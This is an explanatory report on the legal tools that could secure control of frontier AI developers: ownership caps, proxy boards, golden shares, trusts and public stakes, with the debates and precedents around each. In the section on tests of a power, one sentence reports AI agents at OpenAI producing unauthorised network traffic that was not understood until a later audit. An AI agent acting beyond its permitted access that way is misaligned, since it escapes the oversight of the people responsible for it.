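# Can ownership and control restrictions secure who steers a frontier AI developer?

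## How an AI company is controlled, and the tools for limiting who controls it

Ownership and control restrictions are legal rules on who may hold or vote a company's shares and who may choose its directors. Governments have long applied them to industries they consider sensitive, such as defence, airlines, nuclear power and telecoms, and some founders have written similar rules into their companies' charters. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer candidates for such rules. The rules would have to protect steering, which means deciding what a developer trains, releases, sells and refuses to do.

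### From shareholders to staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs the upper part of the chain of control. Shareholders are at the top, but they decide fairly little. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes become directors. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually also remove directors without giving a reason. Beyond that, shareholders vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or a charter amendment, but not on training runs.

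Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The directors ordinarily choose the chief executive too. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough on a board of seven if only four or five directors attend.

Executives come next, and they allocate computing power, set budgets and approve releases. The staff below them train and test the models and write up what they find. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI kept that framework as its foundation when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet new legal requirements.

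Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the company's safety rules, and the board approves them in consultation with an outside trust. At least 200 employees see the company's unredacted risk reports. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board hears about these reports every quarter, and promptly if an investigation confirms one that involves a material safety risk. In both companies, then, directors judge work that people two levels below them have done and described.

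Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, and a balancing decision stands if it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The form therefore allows a board to put the company's purpose ahead of profit, but it doesn't change who chooses the board.

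### Formal and real control

Formal control is the legal right to make or block a decision, through votes, board seats or vetoes. Real control is the ability to settle the decision in practice, whoever holds that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model of two parties to explain how one can have formal control while the other has real control. Here, the two parties can stand for a board and its managers.

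The board has the right to choose among several projects. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose blind. The board studies them and learns their value with probability *E*; the managers do so with probability *e*. A board that has learned the values picks its own favourite, worth *B*. If only the managers know, they recommend the project they like best, which is worth αB to the board on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' aims agree. The board accepts, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be much worse. Its expected payoff is

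*u*ₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*),

where the last term is the cost of its own study. Suppose that *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The board then really decides in 20% of cases, the managers get their way in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8% nothing happens. The board has not given up a single right.

The board could study harder, but the managers would then have less reason to. Their own payoff is *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*), where *b* is what their favourite project is worth to them, β is the share of it they can expect when the board chooses, and *g*ₐ(*e*) is their cost of study. Their effort benefits them only when the board stays ignorant, which happens in a fraction 1 − *E* of cases. With α at 0.5 and *B* at 100, the board in the example earns 56 before the cost of study. If it doubles *E* to 0.4 and the managers slacken to an *e* of 0.6, it earns 58, but its cost of study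 is also higher.

In this model, subordinates make more of the decisions when their superiors are overloaded or when decisions are urgent, and a developer racing its competitors is likely to face both conditions. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates also gain power when several superiors share the right to intervene and must all agree. Adding overseers to an AI company may therefore leave its executives freer than before if the overseers can intervene only when they all agree.

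The law does little to correct the tilt. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them. The model has limits, though, because its board rubber-stamps proposals in the expectation of gaining from them on average. A board that has come to expect harm can refuse without knowing which alternative would be best, but it does have to know that there is something to block.

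The size of a stake is a poor guide to what its holder can do, so regulators have to define control more broadly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks, uses the definition in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*. It covers any power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", including power held through contracts and informal arrangements as well as votes. In the rule's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes and a right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority holders does not.

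### Four possible steerers

A developer's intended governance is the arrangement set out in its charter, contracts and published policies. Four kinds of actor might take control of the developer contrary to that arrangement.

A foreign state could enter at the top of the chain by buying shares, openly or through a company it directs. An investor enters there too, and can also bargain for a board seat or a veto in return for its money. Founders often hold both votes and executive office. A founder who runs the company has the same information as the managers Aghion and Tirole describe, and may also have the legal right to overrule everyone else. The home government can exert influence without owning shares, by legislating, withholding contracts, or demanding special rights before it allows a deal.

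A tool that works against one of these actors may do nothing about the others, and may even let one of them in.

### The tools on an invented company

Suppose a company has seven directors and 100 shares, each with one vote, spread among many shareholders. A buyer then acquires 60 of the shares. At the next election, the buyer outvotes the other shareholders 60 to 40 for each seat and elects all seven directors.

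Some charters limit or delay the buyer's power to fill the board. With cumulative voting, each share carries seven votes, which can all go to one candidate, so the holders of the other 40 shares could elect three directors if they acted together. With a staggered board, only two or three seats come up each year, so the buyer has to wait for a second election to get its majority. Different classes of share can also change who controls the board. If the buyer's 60 shares were non-voting stock, which has a claim on profits but no ordinary vote, the buyer would elect nobody. Or suppose a founder owns ten of the other 40 shares, and those ten are supervoting stock with ten votes each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes and fills the whole board, although the buyer owns 60% of the company.

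An ownership cap limits the shares or votes that one holder, or one class of holders such as foreigners, may have. The Delaware Code's *Stock Transfers* subchapter lets a charter set such a limit and force the sale of anything above it. If the cap is 20 shares, a buyer with 60 of the 100 shares must sell 40. The holders of the other 80 can then elect all seven directors if they vote together, but they may well not. By default, an election needs only 51 shares present, and the candidates with the most votes win. If 31 of the other shares are present and split 16 to 15 between two rival slates, the buyer's 20 votes elect all seven directors. Delaware's takeover rule presumes that a holder of 20% of the votes has control, unless there is proof to the contrary.

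A cap on votes alone limits a buyer less than it appears to. The buyer keeps its 60 shares and casts only 20 votes, but the total number of votes falls to 60, so it still has a third of them. Under the same Delaware Code subchapter, a cap does not bind shares issued before its adoption unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it, so a cap is much easier to adopt at the founding than after investors have arrived.

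The proxy board comes from defence contracting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) tests US companies with security clearances for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Suppose the buyer is foreign and the company does classified work. Under the terms in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, three US citizens take over the votes on the buyer's 60 shares. DCSA must approve all three, and none may have previous ties to either company. They sit on the board and alone elect its other members, so the buyer goes from seven directors to none. The buyer keeps the profits, and the three still need its approval to merge or reorganise the company, sell a substantial part of its assets, pledge its stock, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy.

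A milder version, the special security agreement, lets the buyer keep its ownership rights and have one or two representatives on the board. The board also includes three approved outside directors and one or two cleared officers, who protect the classified work.

A golden share is a share, often a single one, that carries special powers such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. In the invented company, the government would receive share number 101. If that share carries the right to elect one of the seven directors, the buyer elects the other six. The buyer cannot remove the seventh without cause, because the Delaware Code reserves that power for the holders of the class of share that elected the director.

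The US president holds a golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought in 2025. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) used the share to appoint one director and delegated its other powers to a Commerce Department official. Its main power is a veto over listed matters, which include closing or idling plants and moving production or jobs abroad, according to an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle. Paoli (2025) reported that the administration had used its authority to halt a planned plant shutdown in Illinois. The directors elected by Nippon Steel still decide matters outside the list. A golden share in an AI developer would therefore cover model releases only if they were listed.

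Forced divestiture is a government order that an owner sell a company or a stake in it. Until the sale closes, the buyer still elects all seven directors, unless the order also suspends its votes. After that, control of the board depends on who takes the 60 shares. A single new owner can fill every seat. If sixty new owners take one share each, nobody has a majority, and the sitting board's nominees will probably win. The order removes the buyer from control, but it determines who takes over only if the government also picks or approves the new owner. In either case, the executives and staff can stay in their jobs.

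### Four tests of a power

Each of these tools gives somebody a formal power. Whether that power brings real control depends on four things, and a failure in any one of them can make the power useless. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for frontier AI: authority, information, independence and accountability, all of which have to operate while there is still time to change the outcome.

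The first test, reach, is whether a power covers the decision in question. A power to veto mergers, for example, fails this test when the dispute is about a training run.

The holder also needs to receive information about the decision before the company does something that nobody can undo. Even insiders can be slow to understand what has happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but only an audit in July revealed its wider significance. A government designee or an outside trustee would probably have been slower.

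The third is willingness, which fails when the holder knows enough and has the right to act but stands to lose by acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example from banking. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The last test is durability, meaning that nobody can take the power away from its holder. A power fails this test if the party it restrains can rewrite the charter, replace the holder or wait for the power to expire. A proxy agreement under the DCSA rules, for instance, expires after five years.

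The tests apply to someone trying to steer the company as much as to a guard. The buyer with 60 shares and no restrictions has ample reach, and nobody can easily take its votes away. It may do badly on information, because it knows only what the managers have told its seven directors about the next model.

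## The main views on ownership restrictions

People disagree about whether to use ownership and control restrictions on AI developers, and about who should hold the powers they create. Some think votes and board seats can steer a developer, but disagree about whether independent trustees, the public or only private investors should hold them. Others would seek control through contracts, regulation or competition from public AI systems. These positions can overlap. OpenAI, for example, has proposed both federal rules and a government stake in itself.

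### Control rights in independent hands

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its Long-Term Benefit Trust began with how company law makes directors answer to shareholders. Shareholders choose the board, only they can sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, all of which pushes a board to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect the burdens a company places on them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer, so it cannot demand compensation for the risks the developer imposes on it. Anthropic argued that the larger these effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, the less the ordinary arrangement serves the public. It said AI's externalities could be larger than any before, from national security risks to threats to humanity itself.

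Becoming a public benefit corporation would not change whom the directors answer to, so Anthropic also created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and would in time elect most of its board. The company meant the trustees to use their power in extreme events, for instance to make sure that executives had reason to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks even if a competitor might then release first. It did not expect them to interfere in daily business, where it found that profit and public benefit mostly went together.

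Anthropic called the trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to others. It wanted an arrangement that nobody could easily undo when the stakes were high, but doubted anyone could get one right on the first attempt. As a compromise, it allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Citizens could serve as trustees instead of experts picked by a company. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that publishing a model lets more people build on it but does little to give the wider public a say in how AI is governed. One of their alternatives for spreading control beyond a few companies is a golden share that can outvote all the other shares. A perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, would hold the share.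 A committee of citizens would run the trust, and its members could be a representative sample of the public drawn by lot or could be elected by stakeholders. Such a share would be much stronger than the one in U.S. Steel, because it would decide anything put to a shareholder vote. Seger and colleagues gave the idea one sentence in a list that also includes public benefit corporations, democratically selected oversight boards and regulation.

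Both proposals assume that directors follow whoever can elect and remove them, even if that body has no money in the company. They also assume that the trustees or citizens will stay independent once in office and act against a board that knows more than they do.

### A large voting stake for the public

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that the public should share in the wealth AI generates because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on the creative work of tens of millions of people. He also argues that a few very rich people now make the decisions about AI without any democratic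 input, and he wants the public to share in those decisions and be able to slow the technology down. An independent commission would vote the fund's shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, treat financial returns as a fairly small part of the case for a public stake in AI companies. They point out that AI shares might collapse in value, and that even at current prices the dividends would probably come to tens of billions of dollars a year, which is not much in a federal budget. They care more that voters do not elect OpenAI's board and have no say in whether a model favours user engagement over accuracy. They argue that a public stake could add up what citizens want from a technology that affects all of them, whereas markets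 add up what consumers want to buy.

Wilkins and Tucker also think shares can do things that regulation does badly. A public director could have the board withdraw an order to produce misleading content for quick profits, or object to running a data centre on gas. Such decisions are often too particular for a statute.

Shares can also work faster than grants. The Biden administration's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund took two years to commit its grants, and recipients still did not have the money when Trump returned to office and ended the programme. By contrast, the government intervened over U.S. Steel's Illinois plant within months of acquiring its golden share in the company. Wilkins and Tucker also cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which uses its votes to limit executive pay and get employees represented on boards, and France's fund, which pushes companies to disclose more about their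 effect on the climate.

The argument depends on the public being able to control whoever casts its votes, and Wilkins and Tucker concede that this might well not be true of the present US government. A cautious administration might never oppose management, and a corrupt one might use its directors to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation. They would have the government acquire the shares without waiting for a better administration. As a precedent, they cite the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which began as a patchwork of relief under President Hoover in 1932 and became a major investor in housing, infrastructure and energy under Franklin Roosevelt.

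### The case against a government stake

Opponents of a government stake in an AI developer often agree that shares would let officials steer it, and object for that reason. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts less innovation, more favouritism, a weaker position against other countries and threats to free speech. R Street argues that nobody knows in advance which models and businesses will succeed, so the way to find out is to let companies try and fail. A government that owns part of the industry has to decide which firms deserve support, and firms then have reason to please politicians.

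R Street draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later enlisted Kahn to deal with this problem at the board that regulated US airlines, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board.

In a later piece, the R Street Institute argued that any state stake, however small, becomes a means of control once politicians can influence business decisions. R Street calls any partial state holding a "golden share", whether or not it carries special powers. Its clearest example is Renault, whose board asked shareholders in 2015 to keep one vote per share. The French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and defeated the proposal with the help of a law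 that gave long-term shareholders double votes.

R Street's other two cases concern slower damage. The German state kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom when it sold part of the company in 1996. The company then lobbied for rules protecting its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind that of other European countries. Airbus's A380 airliner ran more than two years late after 2006, and the French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs. R Street admits that Airbus also succeeded in challenging Boeing, which makes it a mixed example.

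The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* quotes its senior fellow Adam Thierer calling the plan to take 5% of the company "a troubling move". R Street expects government stakes to do more harm in AI than in other industries, because people use what the models write to form their beliefs, and a government with influence over a developer could influence what people read about that government. R Street compares this with how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US communications regulator, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

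*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, another think tank, criticises the Sanders bill along similar lines and adds an argument from competition law. US law forbids one person to serve on the boards of two competing companies, because competitors with a shared director may stop competing. Under the bill, different people would represent the government at each AI company, but they would all have the same goals and act for the same owner. The bill prohibits using the government's votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but the American Action Forum does not see how anyone could enforce that.

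It also predicts that government stakes will affect customers, since a business choosing an AI supplier might start to ask which one has the best relationship with the White House. An earlier piece, the American Action Forum's *AI*, warns that the government would want its shares to gain value, which could give the companies it part-owns an advantage in winning public contracts.

This view holds only if officials are likely to use a stake for political or private ends and Congress, the courts and elections are too weak to stop them. R Street's preferred alternative, broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, must also be less open to the same abuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that a stake's purpose matters much. It argues that once the government owns shares in private companies, the remaining fight is over who gets to use the power, and that Trump's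 stakes helped create the precedent for Sanders's.

### Control without ownership

Rosenbacke and colleagues look for control in identifiable people who can stop a decision and are accountable if they fail to, though they do not argue against ownership tools. Organisations lose this kind of control gradually, by delegating until nobody is in a position to refuse. A company in that state could change owners and still have no such person.

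One proposal has three measures. A developer would record each consequential decision before acting on it, with the decision-maker's name and any objections. An independent supervisor would work inside the company and could halt a few listed actions: training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and developers would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor. Finally, the developer would publish how long it took to build each new system and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule about which checks must be complete before the next step.

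A developer could start publishing this information immediately without anyone's agreement, but giving an outsider the power to stop its work would require a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision in New York also began by agreement, when the banks' clearing house examined its own members and expelled those that failed. However, a developer ordered to stop years of work could leave the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad, so they think lasting oversight will need a law. Pension funds and asset managers could help as shareholders by using their votes and money to demand that companies name the people who can stop the work.

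Governments can also gain considerable control without buying shares. The US government could station inspectors at a developer, require approval for large training runs, demand security clearances for key staff, restrict who may buy access to a model or ration computing power. Some writers call the gradual accumulation of such powers soft nationalisation. They expect the government to care mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and keeping technology from China, and much less about ordinary commercial products, so it would have little reason to take on the cost and legal trouble of a full takeover. Their possible measures include minority stakes and golden shares, but most don't involve ownership. They are predicting soft nationalisation, not recommending it. Others think a government alarmed enough by superintelligence would find a way past the legal obstacles.

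For this view to hold, a contract or law must be able to create a power to stop a release, and the company's owners must be unable to revoke that power or make it useless. Someone must also be physically able to stop the system, which Rosenbacke and colleagues explicitly assume.

### Rules and public alternatives

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law. OpenAI argues that democratic governments should set the rules for frontier AI, and that no single company or interest group should decide how fast it advances. Governments also have resources that companies lack, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. The proposal builds on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, report serious incidents, protect staff who raise concerns and hire an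 independent auditor every year. In return, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would also have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI systems. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would therefore lack the power to block a release, the one power that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider essential to a supervisor.

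Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier offer a different alternative to shares. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims and do not reject a public stake outright, but they worry about how it would affect the government. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's holding would double too, so the fund's managers would want to sell chips as much as any private investor does. The government would then have a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. Sanders and Schneier suspect this is why some AI billionaires welcome the idea.

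Sanders and Schneier also read the Norwegian record differently from Wilkins and Tucker. Norway's fund has large holdings in oil companies, but these do not seem to have made the companies greener. They argue that the country's dependence on those companies has instead held back its climate policy. They see a similar problem in American public pension funds, where the duty to earn a return overwhelms any wish to direct companies in the public interest.

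Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies to raise money and to influence how companies behave. They would raise the money through taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use. To influence companies, they would have governments build their own AI models and offer them as a public option, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, which public institutions built with properly licensed data and renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier admit that it does not seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance.

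Schneier and Sanders object to public shares in for-profit companies, but not to public ownership itself. Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they proposed turning both companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres.

OpenAI's proposal can work only if Congress passes strong rules, agencies enforce them, and developers follow nonbinding advice. The public option needs a model good enough that customers would switch to it.

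### Questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust the state or whether the public has a claim on AI's profits. But each view also relies on claims about how these tools work in practice, and most of the tools have been tried in other industries.

1. Do ownership caps stop investors from gaining control? Anyone who hopes to protect a developer through its charter needs investors to be unable to recover by contract, or by acting together, what the cap takes away.

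2. Can approved outsiders on a board keep an owner from steering a company while the owner still collects the profits? If they can, independent directors are a stronger safeguard than critics of formal control suppose.

3. Do governments use their golden shares, and for the purposes they gave when they took them? R Street expects constant political interference. Wilkins and Tucker see a fast way to serve the public, and both cite U.S. Steel.

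4. When a government forces an owner to sell, does control really pass to somebody else? If the old owner keeps its influence through technology, contracts or staff, a change of shareholders achieves less than it seems to.

5. Can a private trust or foundation hold a company to its purpose for years, against investors and founders who want something else? Anthropic's case for its trust depends on this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have put the idea into practice.

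6. Can suppliers, lenders and staff steer a developer without owning it? If so, restrictions on shares leave a large gap, but outsiders may also be able to impose safeguards by contract.

7. If the government holds the stake, does anything limit how it uses the power? Wilkins and Tucker rely on Congress, the American Action Forum doubts that legal limits would work, and Sanders and Schneier expect the government's own financial interest to weaken its will to regulate.

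## Do ownership caps stop investors from gaining control?

Some caps apply to any single holder, like the 15% limits at the news agency Reuters and at certain British defence companies. These limits stop one buyer from taking over, but several holders who stay below the limit can still vote together. A cap on all foreigners combined, such as the one for US airlines, addresses that problem for foreign holders but doesn't restrict domestic buyers. A cap can also apply to votes alone, as Volkswagen's did for decades.

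All of these caps limit shares or votes, but an investor can also gain power by lending the company money, supplying something it needs or choosing its managers. US regulators of airlines and nuclear reactors therefore also ask who actually controls the company.

### Virgin America

Under federal law, only a US citizen can run a domestic airline. A company counts as a citizen only if US citizens hold at least 75% of the votes, its president and two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers are citizens, and citizens have "actual control". The US Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) applied these rules to Virgin America, a new airline that Richard Branson's British Virgin Group had planned and launched. The department considered all the circumstances together and asked whether a foreigner had a substantial ability to influence what the airline did.

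The Department of Transportation tentatively found that US citizens held less than the required 75% of Virgin America's votes, although a US investment company, VAI Partners, nominally held exactly that share and named six of the nine voting directors. Most of VAI's money came from Cayman Islands funds and from partnerships with foreign members, and the department treats a partnership as foreign if any partner is foreign. Virgin Group and two of its executives held the other 25%, partly because one executive's 100 shares carried about 1,545 votes each.

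It also found that Virgin Group had actual control. Branson had picked the chief executive, Fred Reid, more than a year before the US investors arrived. The airline's aircraft leases were essentially the ones Virgin had negotiated in 2004. Rival airlines pointed out that Virgin had lent about $132 million, while VAI had so far invested $10 million. The loan agreements let Virgin veto some of the airline's decisions, and the US investors carried little or no risk until the government approved the airline. The officials were most concerned about the licence to use the Virgin name, because it restricted the airline's commercial decisions so much that the airline could hardly act independently. They did not object to an American airline licensing a foreign brand, as long as the airline could survive without it.

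Virgin America offered to change most of these arrangements. The Department added conditions in a second *Order to Show Cause* (2007) and approved the airline two months later in its *Final Order* (2007).

| Source of Virgin Group's influence | What had to change |
|---|---|
| 25% of the votes | A trustee would vote the shares, in proportion to the other shareholders' votes if the US investors' directors saw a conflict of interest |
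| Three board seats | Two seats, and no right to seats on the compensation committee |
| The chief executive | A successor with no past ties to Virgin within six months |
| Loans | No more vetoes, and advance notice to the government of any new Virgin loan |
| Aircraft leases | Less power for Virgin over changes to them |
| The brand licence | Freedom to fly under another name, even against Virgin's British airline, without paying royalties on those flights |
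| Foreign money behind VAI | US funds had to exclude their foreign investors from the airline |

A flight attendants' union objected that Virgin had given up very little, since the airline would not exist without its money. The Department of Transportation agreed that the airline depended on Virgin's money but held that a loan without vetoes or votes was not a means of control. That is open to doubt, because a lender can refuse to lend again, and a company that expects to need more money has reason to keep the lender happy.

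The US investors' commitment was also less permanent than it looked. In 2009 Alaska Airlines asked for an investigation after press reports that these investors might soon be able to sell their 75% stake, according to AviTrader's *Alaska Airlines petitions U.S. DOT to investigate Virgin America's citizenship status* (2009). Virgin America kept its citizenship status by raising capital from investors other than Virgin Group and adding a ninth director, which gave US citizens seven of the nine seats, according to PhocusWire's *Virgin America still a citizen and CEO Cush gets a board seat*.

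The best evidence that the restrictions worked came in 2016, when Alaska bought Virgin America. Branson was unhappy about the sale but wrote that he could not stop it because the government had made some of his shares non-voting. However, shareholders vote on mergers, so a limit on votes should work best there. We can infer much less from the sale about who shaped the airline's everyday business in the previous nine years.

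### Foreign owners of nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing a reactor to a company that a foreigner owns, controls or dominates, but it doesn't set a percentage limit on foreign ownership. The NRC's guidance defines control in nearly the same words as the CFIUS rule, so power over a company counts as control even if the foreigner never uses it.

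The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board refused a licence for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland in its *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012). The applicants had begun as a joint venture between an American company, Constellation, and Électricité de France (EDF), which was 85% owned by the French state. EDF bought out Constellation in 2010. To reassure the NRC, the applicants proposed that a committee of US citizens on their board have the sole right to decide matters that had to stay under American control.

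The judges did not consider whether the committee would work. The Act prohibits foreign ownership, control *or* domination, so they reasoned that ownership alone must sometimes be enough for a refusal, and that the word "owned" would mean nothing if 100% ownership was not enough. The applicants had had almost two years to find an American partner and had none in prospect. The NRC's commissioners refused to review the decision in March 2013, as Power Magazine's *NRC Denies UniStar’s Petition for Review of Foreign-Ownership Issue* reported. They also told their staff to consider whether the foreign ownership rules needed changing, according to HuffPost.

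A project in South Texas raised the opposite problem, because Toshiba's US subsidiary owned only about 10% of it, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. But its American partner had stopped investing in 2011, and Toshiba was paying for the whole licensing process. World Nuclear News' *NINA falls foul of foreign ownership law* reported that the NRC's staff found the project to be under foreign control, mainly because Toshiba was its only source of finance. Writing for the NRC, Burnell (2014) explained in *Untangling Foreign Involvement in New Reactors* that the licensing judges disagreed and accepted Toshiba's role. The NRC announced the project's licences in *Nuclear Innovation North America LLC; South Texas Project, Units 3 and 4* (2016).

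Officials at one agency disagreed about whether a company with a tenth of the shares and all the money was in control. Any test of actual control is harder to get around than a percentage limit, but it is also harder to apply, because the result depends on who judges the investor's influence.

Congress has since removed much of the ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) implements a 2024 law that exempts governments, companies and citizens from 37 countries: India and every member of the OECD group of mostly rich democracies except Turkey. The exemption applies only if the commission finds that the licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the rule would take effect on 7 July. A company like EDF could now own an American reactor outright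 if it passed that review. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the ban still covers plants that reprocess spent fuel or produce plutonium.

The security review now has to provide most of the protection that the ban used to provide. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the new rule but notes that the NRC has never published a method for these reviews, including how much weight to give an applicant's home country.

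The NRC expects the change to bring more foreign investment into the industry. AI developers also need a lot of capital, so a cap on foreign ownership would probably face the same pressure.

### Volkswagen's 20% limit

West Germany privatised Volkswagen in 1960 under a special law. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it had. Major decisions needed 80% of the shares represented at a meeting instead of the usual 75%, so a holder with just over 20% could block them. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, as long as they owned any shares.

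The European Union's highest court ruled against all three provisions in 2007 (Court of Justice of the European Communities, *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital*, 2007). The Court accepted that a voting cap could help or hurt any shareholder. But the federal government and Lower Saxony had each owned 20% when the law was passed. Together, the cap and the blocking rule therefore gave them more influence than their investment would normally have given them, which could deter investors from other countries. Germany argued that it was protecting workers and small shareholders, but could not explain why either group needed these particular rules.

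The ruling was about a law that only the German legislature could change, so it does not settle whether a company may put a cap in its own charter. It also does not rule out every cap set by law, because the Court said that legitimate interests can justify restrictions on investment. A European government that wanted to cap votes in an AI developer would have to show why it needed the cap, and national security would probably be a stronger argument than the ones Germany used.

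Germany revised the law but kept the 20% blocking minority, and the European Commission sued again. The Court ruled in 2013 that Germany had complied in full, according to Gardner Web's *Germany Prevails in “VW Law” Challenge*.

Meanwhile, Porsche had been trying to take over Volkswagen. In September 2008 it disclosed a stake of 35.14%. On 26 October, Porsche SE announced in *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) that it had 42.6% of the voting shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. It wanted to reach 75% and then sign a "domination agreement", which would give it full financial control.

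A cash-settled option pays its owner the difference between a share's market price and a fixed price. It carries no votes, and the owner never receives the share. Allen, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage*, used court records to reconstruct how Porsche's options still took Volkswagen shares off the market. Porsche bought the options from Maple Bank. To protect itself against a rise in the price, Maple bought similar contracts from other banks, which bought the actual shares. Each bank stayed below the 5% disclosure threshold. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* notes that German rules did not require Porsche to disclose cash-settled options either.

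Lower Saxony held 20.1%, which left only 5.8% of the shares for everyone else, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. Investors who had bet on the price falling had to buy shares when few were available. The price rose from €211 to more than €1,005 in two trading days, and these investors lost over €20 billion. Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche deliberately manipulated the market to avoid insolvency. Prosecutors charged two Porsche executives with market abuse but did not win a conviction on that charge.

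A cap on shares or votes would not have counted Porsche's options. An investor could stay within a cap, arrange for friendly banks to hold a large part of the remaining shares, and wait for the cap to be removed. Porsche was challenging the Volkswagen law while it built its stake, according to *Porsche and Volkswagen*. It never got its domination agreement. Lower Saxony could have blocked one, and Porsche's debts forced it to give up the takeover in 2009.

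### State funds in AI companies

Several foreign state funds own stakes in the leading American AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, invested in OpenAI in 2024. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX also invested. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk.

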